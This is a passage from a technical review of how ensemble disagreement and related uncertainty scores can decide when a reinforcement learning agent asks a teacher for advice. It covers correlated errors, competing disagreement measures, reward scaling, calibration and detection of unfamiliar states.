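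More diversity can also make the individual members worse. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained ten separate networks that took turns controlling an agent and learned from all the resulting data. In most of 55 Atari games, a typical member scored lower than a single agent trained alone on the same amount of data. Each member had produced only a tenth of its training data, and Lin and colleagues showed that learning mostly from another policy's experience was enough to cause a similar loss. In four games, they found that sharing more layers between members made them better individually but reduced the variety of their votes on which action to take. An agent that acts on the members' average, as RCMP's does, may not suffer the same loss because it generates its data differently.

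### One network in place of an ensemble

Several recent methods try to obtain an ensemble's uncertainty estimate from one model. The method of Zanger and colleagues uses a fixed random network *g* and a second network *u* that learns from an artificial reward:

*r* = *g*(*s*, *a*) − γ*g*(*s*′, *a*′)

This reward is chosen so that *g* is exactly its value function. If the data cover everywhere the policy leads, *u* can recover *g*. If the policy leads outside the data, nothing corrects *u*'s estimate there, and the error spreads back to earlier states through the targets. The squared difference between *u* and *g* therefore serves as the uncertainty estimate. For infinitely wide networks, half of this squared difference equals, on average, the variance of a full ensemble with separate targets.

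Zanger and colleagues tested the method on a task similar to deciding when to ask for help. An agent had to open a door of a given colour in a gridworld, after learning from a demonstrator that was expert in most layouts but always failed in some. Before each attempt, the agent could reject the colours it was least certain about. On the largest grids, rejecting at random gave an average return of 3.39. Ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 members with prior functions reached 4.64, 6.09 and 6.53, and the new method reached 6.72, about the same as the largest ensemble. Random Network Distillation reached 2.25, worse than random rejection. Most combinations of task and layout were in the data, so novelty was little use for predicting where the agent would fail.

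The result is encouraging, but the theory behind it leaves out how networks learn features, as Zanger and colleagues acknowledge. Shared features are one of the main reasons heads make the same errors.

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) also estimates an ensemble's variance with a single model. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an Epinet, a network that takes a vector of random numbers as an extra input. Each vector produces a different set of value estimates, so the agent can draw as many sets as it needs. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) uses one network to represent a single sampled guess about the values, which it keeps for a whole episode. This suits exploration, but a single guess has no spread, so an agent would need several guesses at once to decide whether to ask for advice at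 a particular step.

### Why disagreement can shrink while error does not

Shared features, data and targets all make the members' errors more alike. A short calculation shows what this does to the signal. Write each of *K* members' estimates as the true value plus an error *eᵢ*. Suppose the errors average zero, each has variance *s*², and any two have correlation *r* between 0 and 1. Such errors behave as if each were the sum of two independent parts,

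*eᵢ* = *c* + *uᵢ*,

where *c* is common to all members and has variance *rs*², and *uᵢ* is private to member *i* and has variance (1 − *r*)*s*².

Subtracting one member's estimate from another's cancels both the true value and *c*. Disagreement therefore depends only on the private parts, and the expected sample variance is *s*²(1 − *r*). Averaging the members divides the private variance by *K* but leaves the common part untouched, so the error variance of their mean is *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*). For five members and *s*² = 1:

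| Correlation *r* | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

The individual members are equally inaccurate in every row. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, disagreement falls to a tenth while the error variance of the mean more than quadruples. An agent with a cutoff of 0.3 would typically ask in the first case, where its average estimate is fairly good, and stay silent in the last, where it is poor. Adding members would barely help, since even an infinite number would only reduce 0.92 to 0.9. (With RCMP's divisor, *K* instead of *K* − 1, the disagreements would be 0.8, 0.4 and 0.08.)

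Bad luck can give ensemble members the same error even with masks. If the agent's first two moves from the square beside the hole both end in the hole, which happens one time in sixteen, both records contain −1. Any member that trains on either record learns −1, although the true value is 0.5.

Disagreement also can't be used to detect a bias that affects all members equally. If every member overestimates by *b*, the squared error of the mean rises by *b*² and the disagreement stays the same. Q-learning tends to create such a bias because its targets use the highest estimate for the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and a member's estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. This affects every member, even when each has separate targets. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*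 (2025) likewise divides an ensemble's error into a systematic overestimate and random noise from initialization and training.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides the errors of panels of judges that score a system's responses into shared and private errors in the same way. It concludes that detecting a shared error from the judges' scores requires an outside reference or further assumptions. A reinforcement learning agent's rewards provide such a reference, but only for what it has tried.

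### Losing diversity during training

Growing agreement is expected as the members learn, but they may come to agree before their errors have shrunk.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, trained two networks of different sizes to reproduce a sine wave, with different starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. The similarity of their outputs, on a standard measure, rose from 0% to 98%. This is not worrying in itself, because both networks had learned the same correct function. Sheikh and Bölöni also examined a game-playing agent with two networks and a shared target. Of the four points in training they highlighted, the networks were most alike at the two where the agent scored worst. This is more worrying, but the result comes from a single training run and does not establish that similarity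 caused the low scores.

Young gives a cleaner example of false agreement. A hidden bit largely determines the answer to a question, but the training data contain no information about the bit, so the best available prediction is an even split between the two answers. As eight networks learned to make that prediction, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty about the answer from not knowing the bit stayed at 0.368. The networks agreed because they all lacked the same information and had learned the same even split. Young's proof covers networks trained until only one best prediction remains, and an agent still in training may not have reached that point.

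Larger networks may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that a wide network already averages over many internal units, much as an ensemble averages over its members. Several wide networks would then resemble several large ensembles, whose averages differ little from one another.

One response is to reward the members for being different. Sheikh and Bölöni added a term to the training loss that favours members whose weights differ in overall size, using measures of income inequality such as the Gini coefficient. With the best choice of measure, the agents earned at least twice as much reward as the alternatives on one game and 50% more on another. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity grids, instead uses a term that pushes the members' average predictions apart. Such terms can prevent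 collapse, but the amount of disagreement then depends on the term's strength. They also do not ensure that the members differ most where they are likely to be wrong, which an agent needs in order to know when to ask for advice.

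## Which kind of disagreement to measure

On a task with four actions, an ensemble of five members produces twenty value estimates for every state, and a rule for asking has to reduce them to one number. RCMP computes the variance across members for each action, then averages over the actions. Other formulas can rank the same states differently, so the choice of formula affects where the agent uses its advice budget.

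### Four scores for the same estimates

One alternative to RCMP's average is the variance of the chosen action. If *a*\* is the action with the highest mean estimate, the score for *K* members is

U(*s*) = var(Q₁(*s*, *a*\*), …, Q*ₖ*(*s*, *a*\*)).

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* uses this score with a noisy network, whose output weights include random noise of a learned size, so a single network can provide the variance. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) computes it from an ensemble with prior functions and treats it as the risk of taking the action.

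In the earlier example with three heads, the variance was 0.14 for moving up and 0.02 for moving right. The average, 0.08, was below the cutoff of 0.11. But the agent was about to move up, so it would ask if it used only the chosen action's variance. The opposite can also happen. If all three heads estimate a familiar move's value at 0.5 and an untried move's value at 1.1, 0 and 0.1, the agent chooses the familiar move because its mean is higher. The chosen action's variance is then zero, even though one head's estimate for the untried move is more than twice as high. The average variance over both actions is about 0.12, which is enough for a request. But averaging becomes less sensitive to disagreement about any one action as the number of actions grows. With the 18 joystick actions of the Atari games, a variance of 1 on a single action adds only 0.06 to the average.

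Vote entropy uses only each member's favourite action. If *v*(*a*) is the share of members that give action *a* their highest estimate, the score is

U(*s*) = −Σₐ *v*(*a*) ln *v*(*a*),

where actions without votes contribute nothing. The score is 0 when the members are unanimous and ln 2, or 0.693, when they split evenly between two actions. (The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms.) *AERO* (2026) uses vote entropy in training language models from preferences, to decide when to consult an outside judge. With few members the score is coarse. Five heads choosing between two actions can produce only three values: 0, 0.50 and 0.67.

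The main proposal in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far several probability distributions lie apart. The agent first turns each head's estimates into probabilities with the softmax function,

π*ᵢ*(*a*) = exp Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) / Σ*_b* exp Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *b*),

where the sum runs over all actions *b*. It then compares the entropy of the average distribution with the average entropy of the separate ones:

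U(*s*) = H((1/*K*) Σ*ᵢ* π*ᵢ*) − (1/*K*) Σ*ᵢ* H(π*ᵢ*), with H(π) = −Σₐ π(*a*) ln π(*a*).

Suppose one head gives two actions the values (1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1). Softmax turns these into probabilities of (0.731, 0.269) and (0.269, 0.731). Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693. Each head's own distribution has an entropy of 0.582, so the divergence is 0.111. The same calculations for two other pairs of heads give the following scores:

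| Head 1 | Head 2 | Average variance | Chosen action's variance | Vote entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| (10, 0) | (14, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

### Disagreement that does not affect the choice

If two heads estimate the values of two actions as (10, 0) and (14, 4), both rate the first action ten points higher. A teacher could only confirm what the agent would have done anyway. But the variance is sixteen times as high as for the estimates (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the heads rank the actions differently and each estimates a one-point loss from the other's choice. An agent that asks for advice when variance is high would therefore use its advice budget on the wrong state.

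Vote entropy produces a different false alarm. Two heads that value a pair of actions at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) split their votes, but the wrong choice loses only 0.1 by each head's estimates. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* uses this comparison to argue against voting. It also reports that in videos of Bootstrapped DQN, well-performing policies agreed at critical points and diverged in less important states. If that pattern is general, a competent agent that used vote entropy to decide when to ask for advice would mostly ask in states where the advice hardly mattered.

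False alarms like the one for (10, 0) and (14, 4) are likely to be common, because targets carry disagreement backwards. If every route from a familiar square runs through the same unfamiliar region, the members will differ about how much reward lies ahead, by roughly the same amount for every action. The average variance splits exactly into a part that reflects this and a part that concerns the choice. Call a head's mean estimate over all actions its level, and the difference between an estimate and that level a relative value. Then

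average variance = variance of the levels + average variance of the relative values.

For (10, 0) and (14, 4), the levels are 5 and 9, which have a variance of 4. The relative values are 5 and −5 for both heads, so their variance across heads is 0. In the other two cases, the levels are equal and all the disagreement is relative. An agent could avoid this false alarm by subtracting each head's level before computing the variance. The actor-critic version of RCMP can't do this because its heads estimate only the level.

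Subtracting the level does not remove every false alarm. For example, the heads (5, 0) and (5, −4) agree on the best action and its value, and differ only about how bad the other action is. Their average variance is 2, and subtracting the level reduces it only to 1. By contrast, the divergence is about 0.002 and the chosen action's variance is 0.

Heads can also agree on an action by chance. Two untrained heads with random estimates for two actions rank the same action first half the time, and five heads all do so one time in sixteen. An agent that asked for advice only when the votes split would not ask in those states, however unfamiliar they were. A large difference in the levels of the heads' estimates could then be a useful warning, even though it does not bear directly on the choice of action.

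There is little direct evidence on which score works best. *When should agents explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) compared two of them as triggers for exploration on Atari games. The agent had two heads with the same learning rule and different starting weights. One trigger was the variance of the heads' estimates. The other ranked the actions under each head and measured how many of the top few the two rankings shared. The ranking trigger seemed to work slightly better, but Pîslar and colleagues call the results preliminary and report that other kinds of exploration seemed to suit other triggers. Exploring also differs from asking for advice because an exploring agent gets no answer from a teacher.

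*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* tests both the divergence and the chosen action's variance, but on different kinds of network. The agent using the divergence needed fewer steps to solve Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, while the agent using the variance needed fewer on Acrobot and Lunar Lander. The networks also learned at different speeds without advice, so these results do not show which measure is better.

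### What a change of reward scale does

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which actions are best, so it should not change a good score for deciding when to ask for advice. Vote entropy stays the same, but the chosen action's variance and RCMP's average variance both grow a hundredfold.

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* argues that a cutoff on the divergence is easier to set across environments because the divergence is bounded. With *K* heads it cannot exceed ln *K*. But the divergence still depends on the reward scale. Multiplying the rewards by ten turns head estimates of (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) into (5, 4) and (4, 5). Softmax depends only on the gaps between actions, which grow from 0.1 to 1, so the divergence rises from 0.001 to 0.111, the same score that (1, 0) and (0, 1) had before. With a cutoff of 0.05, the agent would ask for advice in the rescaled task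 but not in the original.

When the heads' gaps are small, the divergence for two actions is approximately one eighth of the gaps' variance and so grows with the square of the rewards, as the variance does. When the gaps are large, softmax gives nearly all of each head's probability to the action with that head's highest estimate, and the divergence approaches the vote entropy. If the rewards in the first two cases of the table were a hundred times larger, the divergences would be 0.6931 and 0.6926. The score would no longer distinguish an important disagreement from a trivial one, which was the reason for preferring it to votes. Dividing all estimates by a constant before the softmax would prevent this, but the designer would have to match the constant to the size of the rewards, much as with a variance cutoff.

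Nuttall suggests testing the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The reward scale doesn't affect it, but it becomes very large when the mean is near zero, as it may be in an evenly matched game where wins count +1 and losses −1. The other option is to keep the score unchanged and adapt the cutoff. Pîslar and colleagues did this because the size of a trigger signal can vary substantially between tasks and during training.

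### Members that predict a range of returns

The scores so far compare ensemble members' estimates of the average return. In distributional reinforcement learning, each member predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action, usually as a list of quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value that the return falls below with probability τ.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* tests two ways to measure disagreement between such predictions. One uses the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between two heads' quantiles. If Z*ₕ*(τ) is head *h*'s quantile for action *a* in state *s*, and there are *N* levels,

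W(*h*, *h*′) = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* |Z*ₕ*(τ*ᵢ*) − Z*ₕ*′(τ*ᵢ*)|.

The score is the mean of W over all pairs of heads and all actions.

For the gridworld move to the goal from the square beside the hole, an accurate head predicts four equally likely outcomes of −1, 1, 1 and 1. Another head, trained on more falls, might predict −1, −1, 1 and 1. The two predictions differ by 2 at one of the four levels, so their average distance is 0.5.

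The other measure uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes. A parameter α sets what share of the outcomes counts as worst:

CVaR*ₕ*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* Z*ₕ*(ατ*ᵢ*).

The score is the variance of the CVaR across heads, averaged over actions. With α = 0.5, the heads in the example have CVaRs of 0 and −1, so the variance is 0.25. With α = 0.25, both have a CVaR of −1, so the variance is zero even though the heads still disagree about how likely a fall is.

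The Wasserstein distance has no such blind spot, but it also responds to differences that may not matter for safety. If two heads agree on the worst half of the outcomes but differ on the best half, the distance between them is positive, while the CVaR variance at α = 0.5 is zero. The distance also depends on more than the average return. If one head predicts a return of 0 with certainty and another predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability, their ordinary value estimates are equal, but the distance is 1. In the driving tests, agents with the CVaR score succeeded more often in the densest traffic (61% against 58%), but the gap is small for only three training runs.

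Multiplying rewards by ten multiplies the Wasserstein score by ten and the CVaR score by a hundred. Neither score prevents the false alarms described above. If one head's predictions are four points higher than another's for every action and every quantile, the Wasserstein distance is 4 and the variance of CVaR is also 4, even though both heads rank the actions in the same order.

### Separating chance from inexperience

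Predicted distributions also make it possible to score the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The spread within a member's prediction represents chance in the environment, and the differences between members represent inexperience. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define

epistemic = mean over quantiles of the variance over members,

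aleatoric = variance over quantiles of the mean over members,

and prove that the two add up to the total variance of all the predictions. For the heads (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1), the members differ only at the second quantile, where the variance is 1, so the epistemic score is 0.25. The averaged quantiles are −1, 0, 1 and 1, whose variance is about 0.69. The sum is 0.94, the variance of all eight numbers.

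The spread of a single network's quantiles would be a simpler aleatoric score, but Clements and colleagues prove that this estimate is biased in general. In the example, the two heads' own spreads are 0.75 and 1, which average 0.88 instead of 0.69, because each head's errors add to its spread. In states the network has never seen, the predicted spread may reflect the network's weights more than any real randomness.

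They tested the consequences on a small grid with a cliff. Walking along the ledge earned 4.8 on average, but at each windy square the agent had a 5% chance of being knocked off. A safe route earned exactly 4. Two agents penalized actions with a high aleatoric score, and both learned to take the safe route. The agent with the single-network score took longer to find it and fell more often while learning. This agent used its score to choose actions, but a similar overestimate could lead an agent to ask for advice about risks that do not exist.

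The entropies in the divergence formula offer the same separation when the probabilities describe outcomes. *AERO* describes the entropy of an averaged prediction as total uncertainty and the average of the separate entropies as ambiguity that would remain under a fixed model. *When to ASK* (2026), which studies a reinforcement learning agent that asks a language model for help, also uses mean prediction entropy as its aleatoric score. Softmaxed value estimates, however, describe preferences between actions. If two moves lead to the same certain reward, every head gives them equal probability, and the entropy is at its maximum even though no chance is involved.

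### How noise gets into member variance

Sources differ on whether ordinary ensemble disagreement includes chance. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) calls disagreement an epistemic signal that is not meant to capture irreducible randomness. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that ensemble estimates typically contain both epistemic uncertainty and irreducible randomness. Considering the amount of data helps reconcile the two positions.

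With permanent masks that keep half the records, the variance between members after *n* tries is about σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. For the move beside the hole, σ² is 0.75, so the variance between members is about 0.19 after four tries and falls below RCMP's cutoff of 0.11 only after seven. A move with a fixed outcome adds no such variance, even after one try. The extra disagreement is still epistemic, but removing it takes more data when the outcome is noisier.

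Some of this disagreement may never go away. If each member moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards a new, independent outcome at every update, the estimates keep fluctuating around the true average with a variance of σ²/19, or about 0.04 here. A lower learning rate reduces the remaining disagreement. So does training the members on the same outcomes in the same order, because their estimates then fluctuate together.

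Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, propose a score that accounts for how quickly disagreement can be reduced. For a normally distributed estimate with epistemic variance *E* and outcomes with aleatoric variance *A*, one more observation reduces the entropy of the estimate by

½ ln(1 + *E*/*A*).

Suppose two moves both have an epistemic variance of 0.1, but the outcome variance is 0.1 for one and 0.75 for the other. Trying the less noisy move once gives the agent 0.35 nats of information, while trying the noisier one gives 0.06. Disagreement alone would rank the moves equally, even though the agent learns over five times as much from the less noisy one.

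Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used the score to decide which stored experiences an agent should train on. In a test with five options of equal average reward and increasing noise, choosing experiences by the score produced more accurate estimates than choosing them by prediction errors or visit counts. Using prediction errors led the agent to train too often on the noisiest options. On 57 Atari games, an agent using the score also outperformed one that had the same ensemble but used prediction errors.

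Their epistemic term adds the squared distance between the members' mean and the training target, so it can be large even when all members make the same mistake. An agent deciding whether to ask can't compute this distance, because the target depends on a reward and a next state it has not yet observed. It can compute the ratio of disagreement to noise before acting. That ratio suits an agent like RCMP's, for which an answer adds only one noisy record. An agent that also learns to imitate its teacher learns from the action the teacher names, whatever the outcome, so noise is less of a reason for it not to ask.

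### Whether to ask about chance

Da Silva and colleagues base requests on epistemic uncertainty alone, since collecting more samples cannot reduce the aleatoric kind. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* instead describes an agent that asks when either kind exceeds its own cutoff. The example is an intersection with a blocked view. Even after driving through many such intersections, the agent cannot know whether an unseen car is coming this time, and a mistake during training can still cause a crash.

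The teacher may also have information that the agent lacks. In those driving experiments, the teacher was a program with access to the positions of all vehicles, including any that the agent's sensors missed. Its advice could therefore prevent collisions that the agent could not have learned to predict, however much experience it had. Disagreement among ensemble members may not reveal when such advice is needed. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that an ensemble trained to predict the next observation may agree despite hidden vehicles if the visible part of the scene is simple.

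The driving agent computes its aleatoric score only for the action it intends to take, which is the one with the highest CVaR averaged over heads. It averages the heads' quantiles for that action and takes the variance of the lowest fraction α of them. Limiting the score to one action makes endless requests for advice less likely. In the gridworld example, an agent that plans to walk past the hole faces returns of 0.9 or −0.9, with a variance of 0.61 over the full distribution. If it learns to take the detour, its return is always 0.729 and the variance is zero, so it no longer has a reason to ask on that square. But where every route is risky, the score stays high however much the agent learns.

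The variance within the worst outcomes measures how unpredictable those outcomes are, so a dangerous move can score lower than a safer one. With α = 0.5, the score covers the worst half of outcomes. If a move ends in the hole a quarter of the time, that half is split equally between −1 and 1, and the variance is 1. If the move ends in the hole half the time, all of the worst outcomes are −1 and the variance is zero. An agent meant to ask for help when it is in danger would also need to consider the CVaR itself.

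Nuttall tested agents that asked for advice based only on a learned aleatoric score. A "variance network" predicted the average and spread of each action's target, and the agent asked when the spread was high. These agents earned significantly more reward over training than agents that used an ensemble on Cartpole and Acrobot, and about the same on Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. This is weak evidence that agents should ask when outcomes are random, because the standard versions of Cartpole and Acrobot are deterministic once an episode has begun. Much of the spread probably came from targets that shifted as the agent's policy and estimates changed. If so, the score was high partly because the agent was still learning, which is what an epistemic score is supposed to detect.

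## Whether high disagreement marks a bad value estimate

All of these scores rest on the assumption that ensemble members differ most where their average is furthest from the true value. Researchers can check this in a simulator by starting the agent in a chosen state, letting it play on, adding up the discounted rewards and comparing the total with the agent's estimate.

Suppose the value estimates in three states are wrong by 1, 2 and 4, and the standard deviations of the ensemble members' estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Disagreement then ranks the states correctly by error but is only a tenth the size of the errors. This ranking is enough for an agent that asks for advice wherever its disagreement is high compared with other states. An agent that has to keep the chance of a large mistake below some limit also needs good calibration, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches the size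 of the errors.

Simulated returns come from the agent's current policy, so they can't show whether a different policy would earn more. Suppose the gridworld agent has settled on walking past the hole and values that move at 0.45. Its simulated returns will average 0.45 and match the estimate, although the detour is worth 0.729. The agent would still gain from advice, even though its estimate is accurate for its current policy.

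### Ensembles, dropout and variance networks

Nuttall compared ensembles of separate networks with variance networks, which predict the spread of the target, and with Monte Carlo dropout. In Monte Carlo dropout, the agent runs the same state through one network ten times, switching off a random share of the network's units each time, and computes the variance of the ten estimates.

To test calibration, Nuttall ran 100 simulations from the start state and recorded the discounted returns for one action. Each method supplied a mean and a variance, which define a normal distribution. If a method is well calibrated, its 90% interval contains the observed return 90% of the time, its 50% interval 50% of the time, and so on. The calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between these expected shares and the shares of returns that actually fell within each interval.

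None of the three methods was well calibrated on the four control tasks, and they mostly underestimated the true uncertainty. Correlated errors would cause an ensemble to do this. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) points out that members can't be fully independent and still benefit from one another's estimates in their targets.

But Nuttall's test covers only the start state, so it can't show whether disagreement ranks states correctly. The published results come from the end of training, after the agents had made most of their requests. Calibration did not predict how useful a method was for deciding when to ask for advice. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble had a calibration error of 1.11 and the variance network 5.66, yet agents using them earned similar rewards under a fixed cutoff. Nuttall suggests that calibration may matter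 less in action advising than elsewhere.

The test also penalizes an ensemble for leaving out the randomness in outcomes. Nuttall first applied it to a simple regression task with 2,000 training examples, where the outcome was *x* plus random noise. The calibration error was 0.003 for the variance network, 2.71 for dropout and 5.35 for the ensemble. But even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would do badly on this task. In the noisiest region, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and there are about 625 examples, so the average of their noise would have a typical error of only 0.12. A 90% interval for that average extends about 0.2 to either side and contains only 5% of individual outcomes. The ensemble's poor score therefore does not show that its estimate of its own error was wrong.

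The three methods also led agents to ask at very different times. Each task had one cutoff for all methods and a budget of 2,000 requests, of which the agents had made the following numbers early in training:

| Task | By episode | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 30 | 1 | 2,000 | 262 |
| Mountain Car | 150 | 174 | 780 | 2,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 150 | 427 | 2,000 | 1,924 |

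Differences in scale explain some of this, since a cutoff that suits one method may be far too low for another. On Cartpole, dropout's variance also kept rising even after the agent had solved the task, probably because the variance depends on the size of the estimate. If unit *i* contributes *cᵢ* to the estimate, and dropout removes each unit with probability *p* and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the sum of the *cᵢ*². With *p* = 0.8, Nuttall's setting for Cartpole, an estimate of 10 made up of 100 equal contributions has a variance of 4. An estimate of 100 made up in the same way has a variance of 400, however much data supports it. On Cartpole the value estimates grow as the agent learns to keep the pole up for longer, so the variance can grow too.

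### How well disagreement ranks errors

*Perturb and Correct* (2026) reports rank correlations between the variance of several networks' predictions and their squared error. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities rank the cases in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On data similar to the training data, the correlation for ordinary ensembles ranged from 0.32, on a simulated four-legged robot, to 0.91.

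If the ranks of disagreement and error are related as they would be for two normally distributed quantities, an agent that asks for advice in the tenth of states with the highest disagreement would, at a correlation of 0.91, ask in about 72% of the tenth of states with the largest errors. At a correlation of 0.32, it would ask in about 23% of them, compared with 10% if it chose at random.

An uncertainty estimate can be good even if it correlates only moderately with the errors an agent makes. Suppose an agent knows exactly that its errors have a standard deviation of 1 in one state and 2 in another. The error in the second state will be larger only about 70% of the time, because a wide distribution still produces many small errors. Even the best possible score will therefore have a correlation well below 1 when researchers compare it with single errors.

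Value estimates pose difficulties that one-step predictions do not. Zanger and colleagues note that uncertainty about a value accumulates over a potentially long future. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* attributes errors in uncertainty estimates to changing data, limited network capacity, approximate sampling and targets that contain other estimates. It adds that even a biased estimate can help an agent explore. Such errors matter less in exploration than in asking for advice after training, because an exploring agent that overlooks a state can return to it.

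Researchers also need an error measure that doesn't improve just because an ensemble's estimates are more spread out. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus fleet control, ran 50 evaluation episodes per algorithm and compared every head's value estimates with the returns that followed. For each state, it counted only the error of the head closest to the return, after rescaling the estimates. If the return is 5 and three heads predict 2, 5 and 14, the error by this measure is 0, even though the heads' average is 7 and the agent can't identify the correct head. *RE-SAC* states that the figure measures what the heads could represent, not how well calibrated they are.

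Some evidence from robots with learned policies suggests that disagreement predicts failure over whole tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measured the rank correlation between greater uncertainty and lower success rates across a set of long manipulation tasks. The correlation was 0.71 for its own ensemble measure, while perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a policy's own outputs are, had almost no relation to success. Ensembles with two members did about as well as larger ones. This result may not carry over to advice requests, because the ensembles consisted of policies instead of value estimators, and averaging over a task smooths out much of the sampling noise that a small ensemble produces at any single step.

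If disagreement ranks states correctly but has the wrong scale, it is fairly easy to fix. *UNIQ* (2026) normalizes the disagreement of value networks with split conformal calibration. In the standard form of that technique, a designer sets aside some data and divides each observed error there by the model's stated uncertainty. The designer then finds a factor at least as large as, say, 90% of these ratios and multiplies every uncertainty by it. This would correct the three-state example at the start of the section. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a state where the members agree on a wrong value stays at the bottom of the ranking. *UNIQ* also measures errors against training targets instead of full returns, and a target can contain the same mistake as the estimate.

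### New levels with familiar dangers

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained five agents separately on the same small set of levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right towards a coin. In their version, the only danger was lava. They then ran the agents on 1,000 new levels and tried to predict falls into the lava early enough for a person to intervene, which is close to having the agent ask for help.

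The warning score combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five agents' value functions:

U = αμ + βσ.

Kenton and colleagues varied the weights α and β and, for each version, plotted the share of falls predicted against the share of false alarms. Including the standard deviation improved the predictions for agents trained on ten levels when the warning came one step ahead. It helped less when the warning came ten steps ahead or when agents were trained on more levels.

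Predicting a fall one step ahead has limited use in CoinRun because nothing can save the character once it is in mid-air over the lava. A teacher would have to step in before the jump. Kenton and colleagues believe this delay between the mistake and its consequence is also why averaging the five agents' policies did not significantly reduce falls. In a small gridworld, where a wrong move puts the agent in the lava immediately, averaging nine agents' value estimates reduced how often this happened.

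The spread in this experiment may also reflect differences between the agents' policies, as well as error. Each agent's value function predicted the returns of that agent's own policy, so if one agent jumps well and another badly, their value functions should differ even if both are accurate. RCMP's heads, by contrast, all estimate the value of acting well in the same task.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

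Other studies test only whether disagreement is higher in states unlike those in training (out-of-distribution states). *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the first of two such papers by Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, found that bootstrapped value estimates tended to give more reliable uncertainty than dropout over the course of training.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used the variance across ten value heads to detect unfamiliar states. The heads shared a network, and some versions added prior functions. A state was classed as unfamiliar if its variance was more than one standard deviation above the average for the training data. If the variances followed a normal distribution, about 16% of familiar states would exceed that cutoff.

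One test used a board with two rooms. In training, the agent always started on the left and had its goal on the right, and each test configuration moved the start further right and the goal further left. The other test moved the landing pad in Lunar Lander further and further from its training positions. Sedlmeier and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states detected. An F1 of 0.9 could mean that 10% of alarms are false and the detector misses 10% of unfamiliar states.

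On the board, the bootstrapped heads scored 0.674 on the configuration closest to training and up to 0.958 on larger changes. The best score on Lunar Lander was 0.903, which heads with prior functions reached on the largest change. Dropout's scores ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 on the board and from 0.280 to 0.484 on Lunar Lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change.

The high scores are encouraging, but the lowest score for heads, 0.674 on the mildest change, is much weaker than it looks. If half the test states are unfamiliar, a detector that raises an alarm in every state has an F1 of 0.667, so the heads may have provided little useful information on that change. Small changes are also the ones a designer is most likely to overlook.

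Sedlmeier and colleagues found that an agent with bootstrapped heads had lower returns in configurations where the heads disagreed more on average. This links disagreement to poor performance as well as to novelty. But they compared whole configurations, so the result doesn't show that the heads disagreed most in the states where the agent went wrong.

Later results are mixed. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three uncertainty methods on tasks with altered physics or corrupted images. Ensembles detected the changes best, and their performance varied least between environments. However, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that both ensembles and dropout were poor at detecting states made entirely of noise, which should have been easy because pure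 noise looks nothing like the training data. The same study found that agents, including those using ensembles or dropout, learned faster when they explored according to epistemic instead of aleatoric uncertainty. A signal can therefore be useful for exploration during training and still fail to detect meaningless inputs.

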